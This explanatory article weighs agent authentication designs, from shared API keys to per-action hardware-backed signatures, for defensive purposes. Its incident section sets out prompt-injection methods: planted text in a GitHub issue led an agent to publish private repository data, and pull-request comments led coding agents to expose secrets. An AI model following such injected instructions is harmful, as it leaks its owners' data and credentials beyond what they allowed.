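# Matching AI agents' cryptographic identity to risk: when signing every action is worth its cost

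## How does an AI agent prove who it is?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions and software tools carry them out. Agents search databases, make payments, publish code and hand work to other agents, and whoever runs each system they reach has to decide how much proof of identity to demand. Proofs range from a password-like string shared by several programs to a new digital signature for each action, made with a key that never leaves a secure device. Stronger proofs cost more to run and can fail in more ways, so the choice among them is partly economic.

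Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price on 400 pumps, receives a quote of $36,000, and places the order. In both exchanges, the supplier's agent is the *relying party*, the service or agent that receives a request and must decide whether to trust it. Identification is the sender's claim to be the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Authentication is the check on that claim. Authorization is the decision about what the agent may do once its identity is known. For example, the manufacturer may allow this agent to collect unlimited quotes but not spend any money.

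A request can satisfy one of these and fail the next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, such as the manufacturer's own stock database. Its July 2026 revision puts a client name and version number in every request, and the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example "my-app", version 1.0. The sender writes that label, so it identifies the client but doesn't authenticate it. Authentication requires a separate credential, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification on access, leaves optional. A server that does check credentials may accept one and still refuse the action, returning an error that names the missing permission. The client can then ask the issuer for a token with wider scope. Scope matters in purchasing because a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments and still look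 legitimate in the audit logs, according to official guidance described by the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech.

The pump order would more likely travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for requests between agents that reached its first stable version in March 2026. Shopping and merchant agents use it for product discovery, pricing and order fulfillment, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The operator of an A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a file listing the agent's skills and the address where others should send work. A2A does not issue credentials. The software company Red Hat (2025) explains that the client obtains them elsewhere and puts them in the header of each request, and the server must check every request.

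The supplier must also prove who it is. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack in which a false card copies a trusted one but changes the address, sending the order and any reusable credential with it to an impostor. A2A now lets publishers sign their cards, which exposes any alteration. The purchasing agent's operator must still decide whether to buy from the organization behind the signing key.

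### Secrets, keys and certificates

The simplest credential is a *bearer token*, a string that works for anyone who holds it. API keys, the long-lived strings that software services give to their customers' programs, work the same way. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) standardized the use of bearer tokens under OAuth, a system that lets an account owner give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program sends the token in a header of each request, and the service checks that the token is valid. The paper's sample token expires after 3,600 seconds, so a thief who copies it can use it only for the rest of that hour. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Back to the Future* that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity".

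An API key is in effect a *shared secret*, since both sides depend on the same string. It is safer to send a *message authentication code* than the secret itself. The sender computes a short value, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), from the secret *k* and the message *m*, then sends *m* and *t*. The receiver repeats the computation with its own copy of *k* and compares the results. If someone along the way has changed 400 pumps to 4,000, the values differ. But the receiver can also compute *t*, which limits its value as evidence in a dispute.

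A *digital signature* uses two keys. The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the software computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). To check the signature, the supplier computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* was made from exactly that message with the matching private key. The supplier can therefore check an order without holding anything that would let it forge one.

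A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, issued by an authority that the relying party already trusts. It is needed because the key itself doesn't include its owner's name. Web browsers rely on certificates whenever they open an encrypted connection under TLS (Transport Layer Security), though usually only the server presents one. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, so each side authenticates the other before any order passes between them.

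Agents that start and stop all day need to receive their certificates automatically, because nobody can deliver them by hand. A *workload credential* is a short-lived certificate or token that a running program receives after a check of its environment. The usual example is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each program a name inside a *trust domain*, such as one company or one department. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates SPIFFE the most mature option for authenticating agents. In SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, a server holds the certificate that signs every identity in its domain, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*. A new program calls a local interface without presenting any secret. SPIRE inspects the calling process and, if its properties pass the check, returns a private key and a short-lived certificate, with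 replacements available before they expire. SPIFFE also defines a token form but advises using certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it.

A *key-bound token* brings a similar protection to OAuth. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one version. When the agent requests a token, it also sends a signed proof, and the authorization server ties the token to the agent's public key. The agent then sends a new proof with every request, a signature over the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) provides the same protection by tying the token to the certificate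 that the agent presents in mutual TLS.

### Six arrangements, from light to heavy

An operator can combine these tools in six ways. The table shows what accompanies the pump order in each case and what a thief would need to place a false one.

| Arrangement | What accompanies the order | What a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared long-lived key | An API key that several programs use | Any one copy of the key, which works until someone replaces it |
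| 2. Short-lived bearer token | A token good for minutes or an hour | The token, before it expires |
| 3. Workload credential or key-bound token | Proof that the sender holds a particular private key | The private key; a copied certificate or key-bound token is useless alone |
| 4. Signature on each action | A signature over the content of the order | The signing key |
| 5. Signature on each action, key in a hardware keystore | The same signature, from a device that never releases the key | Control of the agent's machine, for as long as the thief wants signatures |
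| 6. Signature from a hardware keystore, with a person's approval | The signature and a person's approval of this order | Control of the machine, and also the person's means of approval or the person's consent by deception |

Arrangement 1 remains the most common. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. Most of the rest lend the agent a human employee's credentials. In either case, the supplier's log shows that someone with the manufacturer's key or an employee's login ordered the pumps, but not which program did.

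Signing each action protects against key theft no better than a workload credential or a key-bound token, since anyone who copies the private key can defeat all three. It may protect less well if the operator keeps one signing key for months while the workload system replaces its keys automatically. The advantage of signing each action is that the signature can cover the body of the request, which contains the number of pumps and the price. A DPoP proof does not cover the body. Fett and colleagues left it out to avoid the difficulty of putting HTTP messages into one standard form, and they rely on TLS to protect it. If a gateway between the two companies decrypts the request and changes the quantity, the DPoP proof remains valid, whereas a signature over the content of the order would fail verification. Backman, Richer and Sporny provide a standard way to sign chosen parts of an HTTP message,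 which allows for intermediaries that legitimately change the message before it arrives.

A hardware keystore prevents a private key from being copied, but an intruder who has taken over the agent's machine can still make the device sign. Fett and colleagues describe the same limit in web browsers, where hostile code inside the client can use a private key that it cannot extract. They write that there is most likely no feasible defense at that layer other than keeping such code out. The code can also create proofs with future timestamps and steal them for later use, so a server may require each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server chooses.

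Requiring a person's approval also hinders the intruder, but only if the person approves on a separate device and reads what it displays. The second condition is more likely to fail. NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who get many prompts learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep working.

### Why agents are a hard case

Engineers designed these tools for ordinary software and its users, and they suit agents less well in several ways. One is that agents are easy to copy. An operator can run a thousand copies of the same model with the same instructions, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no deterministic method exists to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones. If the key is in a configuration file, every copy has it, so the supplier cannot tell which copy ordered the pumps, or whether two of them did. Workload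 credentials help because they can distinguish running instances. Otsuka and colleagues add that only tying an instance to hardware can enforce its uniqueness.

Agents may also run for only seconds. An agent that starts, requests a single quote and stops does not need a key that lasts a year, and someone could find that key after the agent has stopped. NIST observes that not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realizes that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. When agents start and stop this quickly, administrators cannot register each key by hand.

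Agents also start other agents. The purchasing agent might launch one helper for each supplier, and each helper needs some of its authority. If the parent simply passes down its own credential, every helper can spend $36,000. Permissions should instead narrow at each handover, so that a helper that only collects quotes cannot place orders. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a relying party verify a chain of several handovers.

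The last and most awkward property is that outsiders' text can steer an agent. A purchasing agent has to read quotes, web pages and agent cards, and an attacker can place instructions in them that the language model then follows. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Ghumare notes that the descriptions and sample prompts in an agent card can contain such instructions. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content", so if a hostile supplier's card led the agent to order 4,000 pumps, the order would still go out under a genuine key with a valid signature.

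Specialists disagree about whether existing tools are adequate for identifying agents. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity needs a design from first principles. NIST holds that OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP already provide a foundation, and that current deployments mostly repeat old mistakes such as shared keys and overly broad permissions. NIST's position seems stronger on copying and short lives, since automatic short-lived credentials largely address both. Long chains of agents remain an unsolved problem. To address steering, Ramil and colleagues propose binding an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and a record of its behavior. The fingerprint would reveal a substituted model but not injected text, which leaves the model unchanged, and the behavioral record can flag a bad order only after the agent has begun to act oddly. None of the six arrangements prevents steering,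 though a person who reads the order before approving it may catch the result.

In February 2026, NIST asked the public what constitutes strong authentication for an AI agent, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One answer probably can't fit every agent, or even every request from the same agent. A supplier loses very little by answering a false request for a quote, but a false order could lead it to ship $36,000 worth of pumps. The practical question is how elaborate a given agent's authentication needs to be, and for which of its requests.

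## Which recent credential thefts would stronger identity have stopped?

An operator can use only the credentials that a service accepts, and many services still require a plain string as the credential. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined 5,205 open-source repositories for MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to a particular tool or service. It found that 88% of the servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived keys to a user's account, and only 8.5% use OAuth.

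These figures are rough. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells protection for this kind of credential. A language model did the classifying by reading each repository's README file (the instructions for users), not its code. About 30% of the repositories contained no real server, so the percentages seem to describe roughly 3,600 servers. Skverer thinks the model probably misjudged whether a server needs credentials at all, which makes the 88% doubtful. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, but even if all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would reach only about 35%, still well behind static keys.

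Server developers cannot fix all of this themselves. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many of the services MCP servers connect to don't support it, so users have to hand over an API key instead.

The keys then end up in places that are easy to read. Skverer found that 79% of the servers with API keys take them from environment variables, settings that a program passes on to other programs it starts. Popular setup guides often tell users to type the key straight into a configuration file, and some users later publish that file along with their code. The security company GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for exposed secrets. It found 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). That total covers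 all software. MCP configuration files, the part closest to agents, contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 were valid.

Surveys of how organizations run their agents agree less. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of their organizations run agents on shared service accounts, 31% under a human user's identity and 36% under the agent's own identity (respondents could give several answers). A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed. In the Alliance's earlier survey of 285 people, run in September and October 2025, 44% said they used or planned to use static API keys (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The sponsor, Strata Identity, repeats the number without the word "planned". The sponsors of both surveys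 sell identity products and helped write the questions.

Otsuka and colleagues take their 45.6% figure for shared API keys from another publication. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 54.5% of organizations said they enforce a unique identity for each agent, and only 3% admitted that agents share or inherit credentials. AInauten's *The agent security gap* reports that only about a third of the 107 enterprises VentureBeat surveyed give every agent its own identity. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between these results, since a company can require unique identities while some of its teams still share keys. Sharing is clearly common, but none of these surveys gives a reliable estimate of how common.

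### Agents that outsiders steered

An attacker can copy a credential and use it from another computer, or leave it in place and steer the agent that holds it. Key-bound tokens and hardware keystores work only against copying.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) applies a proposed design to four of the five incidents below. The design resembles arrangement 6. It keeps a separate hardware key for each service, requires a person's approval for risky actions, and adds a *mandate*, a statement signed by a person that limits what the agent's credential may do. Nobody has built the design, and Ganesan describes the verdicts on the four incidents as qualitative judgments.

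The GitHub MCP leak of May 2025 is the clearest case of steering. Researchers demonstrated it on repositories they had set up for the purpose. They posted a bug report on a public repository and included instructions for any agent that read it. When the owner asked an agent to look through the open reports, the agent followed those instructions, read the owner's private repositories and published some of their contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that the leak exposed the names of private projects, the fictional owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

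The attackers never held a credential. They had access only while the agent was following their text, though anyone who copied the published data could keep it. Arrangements 1 to 5 would have made no difference, because GitHub would still have received a valid token, or a valid signature from a hardware key, for the requests that leaked the data. Arrangement 6 might have stopped the leak, but the demonstration gives some reason for doubt. The agent's software, Claude Desktop, already asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

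Narrower permissions would have been more dependable. Ganesan attributes the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach, and thinks a mandate naming the permitted repositories would have contained it. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. Either measure could work with an ordinary bearer token.

In "Comment and Control", security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got three AI agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, to leak credentials. The agents ran inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Text in a pull request or comment led the agents to find secrets in their environment and post them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. The researchers obtained a complete API key from Google's agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents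 Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. A thief could have used such a key from anywhere, at the owner's expense, until the owner replaced it.

This too was a demonstration, but the weakness exists well beyond three products. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that found 4,174 GitHub workflows an outsider could hijack. These workflows feed outsiders' text to an agent that can reach secrets and disclose them. Exposure depends on how a project is configured, since GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from some pull requests that come from outside copies of a repository (OODA Loop, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*). All three companies confirmed the findings. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added warnings to the agent's instructions and Anthropic's removed one tool, which left the underlying problem in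 place in both cases.

Stronger credentials would have helped here because the attackers wanted to steal secrets. A short-lived token would have limited the loss. A key-bound token might have too, but an agent that can run commands may also be able to find the private key if it is in a file or in memory. A hardware keystore prevents the key from being copied. Ganesan goes further and classes the attack as blocked, because the proposed design leaves no secrets in the agent's environment. That seems right for theft, but the attacker could still steer the agent, as in the GitHub MCP case, into doing whatever its permissions allow while the job runs.

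### Credentials that thieves copied

The other three incidents exposed real credentials, mostly developers' own. These incidents matter here because coding agents usually work with whatever keys they find on a developer's machine.

In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages from Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The packages searched each machine that installed them for credentials and posted what they found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* reports 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, with over 1,100 still valid. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that most of the stolen credentials were GitHub OAuth keys and personal access tokens. The malware also tried to use AI command-line tools already on the machine, including Claude and Gemini, to look for secrets.

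In a second wave, the attackers used credentials that still worked to turn private repositories public. GitGuardian puts the number at 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 more secrets in them. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* gives a lower figure of at least 6,700. GitHub disabled the repositories that held the stolen data, but that did not cancel the credentials. Owners had to revoke and replace every token and key that might have leaked, as Wiz's *s1ngularity* advised.

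Short-lived tokens would have limited this attack considerably, because many would have expired before the second wave. Private keys kept in ordinary files would have helped much less. The malware was already looking for SSH keys, the private keys developers use to log in to servers, and could have taken an agent's signing key the same way. If that key had been in a hardware keystore, the thieves could not have used it from their own computers.

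The thieves could still have asked the keystore for signatures while the malware was running. Ganesan's design tries to prevent this by checking which program is asking, but Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made the request. Even so, the thieves would have had to do all their damage from the infected machines, and requiring approval would have given a person a chance to stop the most damaging actions.

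Shai-Hulud is a worm that spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, from 2025 into 2026. It took npm and GitHub tokens from machines that installed an infected package, then published copies of itself in packages the victims maintained. In one campaign, attackers also used GitHub's automated jobs to extract more secrets and made private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*.

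In the second wave, which began on 24 November 2025, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 were still valid when it analyzed them, and each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The valid secrets included 581 GitHub personal access tokens and 386 GitHub OAuth tokens, each of which could be used to open code repositories or alter automated jobs. Build servers made up 59% of the machines, so many of the exposed credentials belonged to infrastructure that whole teams share.

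Expiry would have helped less against the worm than in the Nx case. Most of the old tokens would have stopped working, but a worm acts without waiting for its author, so it can still use a token that lasts an hour if it runs within that hour. Hardware keys would have prevented the use of stolen credentials on other machines, but a worm on a maintainer's own computer could request a signature and publish from there. Ganesan classes the worm as blocked, a verdict that depends heavily on requiring a person to approve each publication. Approval looks more promising here than in the GitHub MCP case, because a maintainer who has released nothing that day has an obvious reason to refuse, while a user who has just asked an agent to work on GitHub expects GitHub requests.

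OpenClaw users exposed their own credentials, without any attacker. OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian detected more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users had made public. One was a token for the note-taking service Notion that opened a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation. Another set gave full control of a financial technology startup's server cluster. GitGuardian doesn't say how long these credentials kept working, but its wider data suggest that leaked secrets can stay valid for years. More than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

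Even arrangement 2 would have prevented most of this harm, since a published token would usually have expired before a stranger found it. A key-bound token would have been useless to the stranger from the start, provided that the private key was not in the same folder. Keeping the key in hardware would have removed that condition, but at more expense than the problem required. However, some services will issue OpenClaw's users only a long-lived key.

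No attacker in these cases altered a genuine request in transit, which a signature over the content would have exposed, and none needed to steal an issuer's signing key. Arrangements 3 and 4 share a column in the table because the results for both depend on whether the thief could copy a private key held in software. Arrangement 1 has no column because it would have changed none of the outcomes.

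| Incident | 2. Short-lived token | 3 and 4. Private key in software | 5. Key in hardware | 6. Key in hardware, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | No difference | No difference | No difference | Stopped only if the person read the request |
| Comment and Control | Limited | Limited at best | Theft stopped, steering not | Theft stopped, steering limited |
| Nx | Limited | Limited at best | Limited to infected machines | Stopped unless someone approved by mistake |
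| Shai-Hulud | Slightly limited | Slightly limited | Limited to infected machines | Stopped unless someone approved by mistake |
| OpenClaw | Mostly stopped | Stopped if the key was stored elsewhere | Stopped | Stopped |

The five cases in the table were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often steering happens compared with theft. Two were researchers' demonstrations. The other three are well documented largely because the stolen or exposed secrets appeared in public, where a company that scans for secrets could count them. A steered agent that quietly misuses its own access leaves no such public record.

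## What does signing each action add to an authenticated session?

In an authenticated session, the purchasing agent connects to the supplier over mutual TLS, and the supplier treats everything that arrives over that connection as coming from the manufacturer. Under *per-action signing*, the agent also makes a new digital signature over the content of each action. This would have worked no better than a key-bound token against the thefts described above, but it protects the order itself, both on its way to the supplier and in any later dispute.

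### One signed order, step by step

Suppose the agent orders 400 pumps at noon UTC on 5 December 2026 and signs the request using the standard in *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024).

The agent's software first chooses which parts of the request to sign. Here it chooses the method (POST, which submits data), host, path and content type, and leaves out headers that intermediaries routinely change. The standard has no direct way to sign the body, which contains the quantity and price, so the software hashes the body, puts the hash in a header named Content-Digest and signs that header.

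Next, the software writes the chosen parts in a fixed form, the *signature base*:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": orders.supplier.example
"@path": /orders
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-type" "content-digest");created=1796472000;
    expires=1796472060;nonce="b3k9x2";keyid="purchasing-agent"
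```

The signature base needs a fixed form because HTTP allows machines along the route to reorder headers, change the capitalization of their names and merge repeated ones. These changes are harmless to the request, but a signature fails if a single byte of the signed text differs. The rules for the signature base remove these differences, so each company can build the same text from its own copy of the request.

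The last entry, wrapped here over three lines, lists the signed parts. It also gives the time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, an expiry time one minute later, a single-use value called a *nonce*, and the name of the key. The signature covers this entry too, so shortening the list or changing the time invalidates the signature.

The software signs the base with the agent's private key. It doesn't send the base itself, but adds two headers to the request. One repeats the base's last entry, and the other contains the signature.

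To check the signature, the supplier needs the agent's public key. Backman and colleagues leave the lookup to each application, so the manufacturer might register its key with the supplier in advance. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that automated clients send a header that helps the receiver find a directory of keys at a standard address. Either way, the supplier must still decide whether to accept orders under that key, since an attacker can also make valid signatures with their own key.

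The supplier's software then confirms that the signature covers every required part, that the time is recent and that the nonce is new. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and verifies the signature against it. Finally, it hashes the body and compares the result with Content-Digest. If a gateway has changed 400 pumps to 4,000, the hashes differ, and if the gateway has also replaced the hash, signature verification fails. A supplier that skips the hash comparison has no protection against a changed quantity, because the signature covers the Content-Digest header and not the body itself.

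The signature on a request may not cover the body, where an order would be. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft that has agents sign every request, lists message integrity among the benefits. Yet *Signature-Key* (2026), a draft on sending public keys with requests, gives an example signature that covers the method, host, path and key but not the body. TinyFish, which builds web agents, reports that the profile in Meunier and Major's draft requires only the host or full address and a few parameters such as the time, and makes the method, path and body hash optional. That may be enough for a website that only needs to identify whose bot is visiting. A supplier that takes orders should refuse any request whose signature leaves out the body hash.

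### What DPoP and mutual TLS leave uncovered

The supplier doesn't need to look up a key to check a DPoP proof, because the proof contains the public key. The server compares that key with the one tied to the access token. The proof doesn't cover the request body, and it covers the address only up to the question mark. If the supplier's system took orders at an address ending in "?quantity=400", the proof would still be valid if the quantity were changed. Fett and colleagues allow developers to add other parts of the request to the proof, but the two companies would have to agree on their own format for doing so.

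| | Mutual TLS | DPoP proof | HTTP message signature with body hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent proves it holds the key | When the connection opens | On every request | On every request |
| What the proof covers | The connection | Method, address without its query, time, unique identifier, token | The parts the agent lists, and the body |
| If a gateway changes the quantity | Supplier doesn't notice | Supplier doesn't notice | Check fails |
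| What the supplier can show later | Its own log | That the key's holder prepared some request to that address | The order, with a signature over it |

An order could be changed at a gateway that decrypts requests, at a proxy that might inspect the manufacturer's outgoing traffic, or in a queue where it might wait until the order system is free. TLS protects each connection separately, so it cannot reveal a change made at any of these points. If the agent signs the order's content, the order system can check what the agent sent without trusting every machine in between.

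However, many queues keep only the body of a request, and the order system can't rebuild the signature base without the method, host, path and signature headers. A signature with a one-minute expiry will also expire if the order waits in the queue for two hours, so the gateway should check the time and nonce on arrival, and the order system should check the signature and body hash later.

Signing each action ties it to one key. A gateway may carry requests from fifty agents over a single connection to the order system, which receives only the gateway's certificate. If each agent signs with its own key, the order system can identify which agent placed each order.

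If the agent connects directly to the program that fills its order, TLS already protects the order quantity, and per-action signing adds only a record that someone else can check later. TLS cannot supply that record because, once the connection is open, it protects the data with keys that both sides hold. The agent still needs TLS, since signing doesn't hide the order.

### Settling a dispute between two companies

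Suppose the supplier ships 4,000 pumps and sends an invoice for $360,000. The manufacturer replies that its agent ordered 400, and the companies go to an arbitrator.

If the manufacturer and supplier had protected their orders with a message authentication code, the supplier could show the arbitrator an order for 4,000 pumps with a valid code. But both companies hold the secret key, so either could have computed that code. The arbitrator could not tell from it whether the manufacturer placed the order and now regrets it, or the supplier forged it afterwards.

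The supplier could not forge a digital signature in this way. If it produces an order for 4,000 pumps with a valid signature, someone with access to the manufacturer's private key signed that order. If the only validly signed order it can produce is for 400, the record does not support its invoice.

Companies that want this kind of evidence need to check which algorithm they are adopting. Backman and colleagues use the word "signature" for both digital signatures and message authentication codes, and one of the six algorithms in their standard is a message authentication code. A system that uses it can follow the standard on every request and still produce no evidence that the arbitrator can use.

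The manufacturer needs evidence too, in case the supplier later denies accepting the order. The standard lets the supplier sign its response together with parts of the request, including the body hash. The manufacturer can then show that the supplier answered an order for exactly 400 pumps. Backman and colleagues advise against signing only the agent's signature instead, because an attacker can sometimes construct a key that makes the same signature valid for a different message.

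### Records chained by hashes

Signatures show that each stored order is genuine, but not that the file is complete. If the manufacturer sent a signed cancellation and the supplier deleted it, the remaining orders would still verify.

A *hash chain* makes such deletions visible. Each new record *r* gets a number *n* and a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

If someone edits record 5, its hash no longer matches the one used in record 6. If someone removes record 5, the record numbers have a gap. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that keeps this kind of log. The gateway hashes fingerprints of the contents rather than the contents themselves, so the operator can erase personal data without breaking the chain.

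A chain alone doesn't stop whoever runs the log from changing record 5 and recomputing every hash after it. Kodathala proposes regularly storing the latest hash somewhere the operator can't rewrite it. For example, the supplier could send it to the manufacturer every evening. If the supplier later changed any of that day's records, the recomputed hash wouldn't match the manufacturer's copy. The supplier could still leave the cancellation out of the log from the start, which is another reason for the manufacturer to insist on signed responses.

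### What non-repudiation means in law

Security engineers call a record *non-repudiable* if the party that made it cannot credibly deny having done so. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe a design that checks cryptographic proof whenever an agent uses a tool, a data source, a prompt or stored context. One of its aims is to provide non-repudiable audit trails for all operations. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells this type of protection. The design assumes that attackers may obtain private keys. An order that a thief signed with the manufacturer's key looks exactly like a genuine one, so the audit trail can establish which key was used to sign it but not who used it.

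That second question is the one a court would care about. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 accepts contracts formed by an "electronic agent" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets a party prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. A valid signature from a well-guarded key should therefore carry considerable weight, but the manufacturer can argue that the key was stolen or that the agent had no authority to spend $360,000.

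A dispute over a signed order is harder to settle when a program holds the key. A person who signs an order has at least had the chance to read it, whereas an agent's signature shows only that some software with access to the key ran. A manufacturer and its supplier can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in their contract that orders signed with a certain key bind the manufacturer up to, say, $50,000, until it reports the key stolen.

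In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that legislators create a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so an injured party could tell whose agent had acted. The owners wouldn't be liable for everything the agent signed, but they would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

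### Getting by with fewer signatures

An agent may make dozens of tool calls to carry out one instruction, and signing each call separately takes time and requires key management. A system can reduce this overhead by authenticating the person's instruction and then checking the calls that follow from it against a policy.

In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, a gateway decides whether to allow each of an agent's tool calls. When a purchasing manager tells the agent to buy 400 pumps, for example, the manager's software computes a message authentication code over the manager's identity, the session, a hash of the instruction, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks the code and records the instruction as the session's active message. For a limited time afterwards, each of the agent's tool calls must include that message's identifier. The gateway looks up what this manager may do,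 checks details such as file paths and recipients, and applies rate limits before allowing or refusing the call. The policy is stored on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Some models refused most of the attacks and others fewer than half, but the gateway blocked every dangerous call they attempted. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was guaranteed, because the test policy denied the caller those tools. A more informative comparison used nine cases adapted from a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the details of each call but did not authenticate the user blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use, so only the identity check could tell them apart. Kodathala rebuilt the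 simpler design for this comparison instead of running an existing product.

Authenticating the instruction helps much less when hostile text steers the agent while it is working for the right person. In a simulated banking test, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that served the attacker, and the list would have worked just as well without user authentication. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. If text on a supplier's web page led the agent to order 4,000 pumps, aiAuthZ would stop the order only if the manager's policy limited quantity or price.

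The design also produces weak evidence for outsiders. Kodathala notes that the gateway holds the same secret as the user, so it could create a valid code. He suggests digital signatures for companies that need proof against the gateway's operator. The tool calls themselves are unsigned, so only an entry in the manufacturer's log links an instruction to an order. That seems adequate for a company supervising its own agents, but a supplier in a dispute over 4,000 pumps would want evidence it could check for itself.

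Batching keeps the digital signature but spreads it over many actions, using a structure called a *Merkle tree*. Suppose the agent takes eight actions, and the fifth is the pump order. Its software hashes each action to get H1 to H8, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left:

```
                  Root (signed)
                /               \
          H1234                   H5678
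         /     \                 /     \
      H12       H34           H56       H78
     /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4       H5   H6   H7   H8
```

This takes 15 hashes, which take little compute, and one signature on the root. The agent sends the supplier the order, the signed root and the hashes H6, H78 and H1234. The supplier hashes the order to get H5, combines it with H6 to get H56, combines that with H78 to get H5678, and combines that with H1234 to get a root. If this matches the signed root, the order was in the batch and no detail, such as the quantity, has changed since the agent signed.

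The proof grows slowly with batch size. To prove one action in a batch of 1,024, the supplier would need ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. With a plain hash chain, checking the first of 1,024 records against a signed final hash would require processing every later record.

Each action must still include its own recipient, time and nonce, because the signature covers only the root and doesn't stop someone from submitting the same order twice. It should also include some random data. Without it, if the sixth action was a simple request to a competitor, the supplier that receives H6 could hash likely versions of the request until one matched H6.

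The main drawback of batching is that no action is signed until the batch closes. If the agent's machine crashes before then, after seven actions, all seven are left unsigned. Batching therefore suits actions that need a record but don't need proof before the other side responds, such as requests for quotes. For the $36,000 order, the supplier should wait for the signed root before shipping, or ask for a separate signature.

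### Where request signing breaks

Many signatures fail to verify because a machine between the client and the server changes the request during normal operation. In an example from Backman and colleagues, a proxy receives a signed request for a public host name and forwards it to an internal one. The client signed the public host name, so the signature no longer matches the request that arrives. Compressing the body in transit causes a similar failure because it changes the body's hash.

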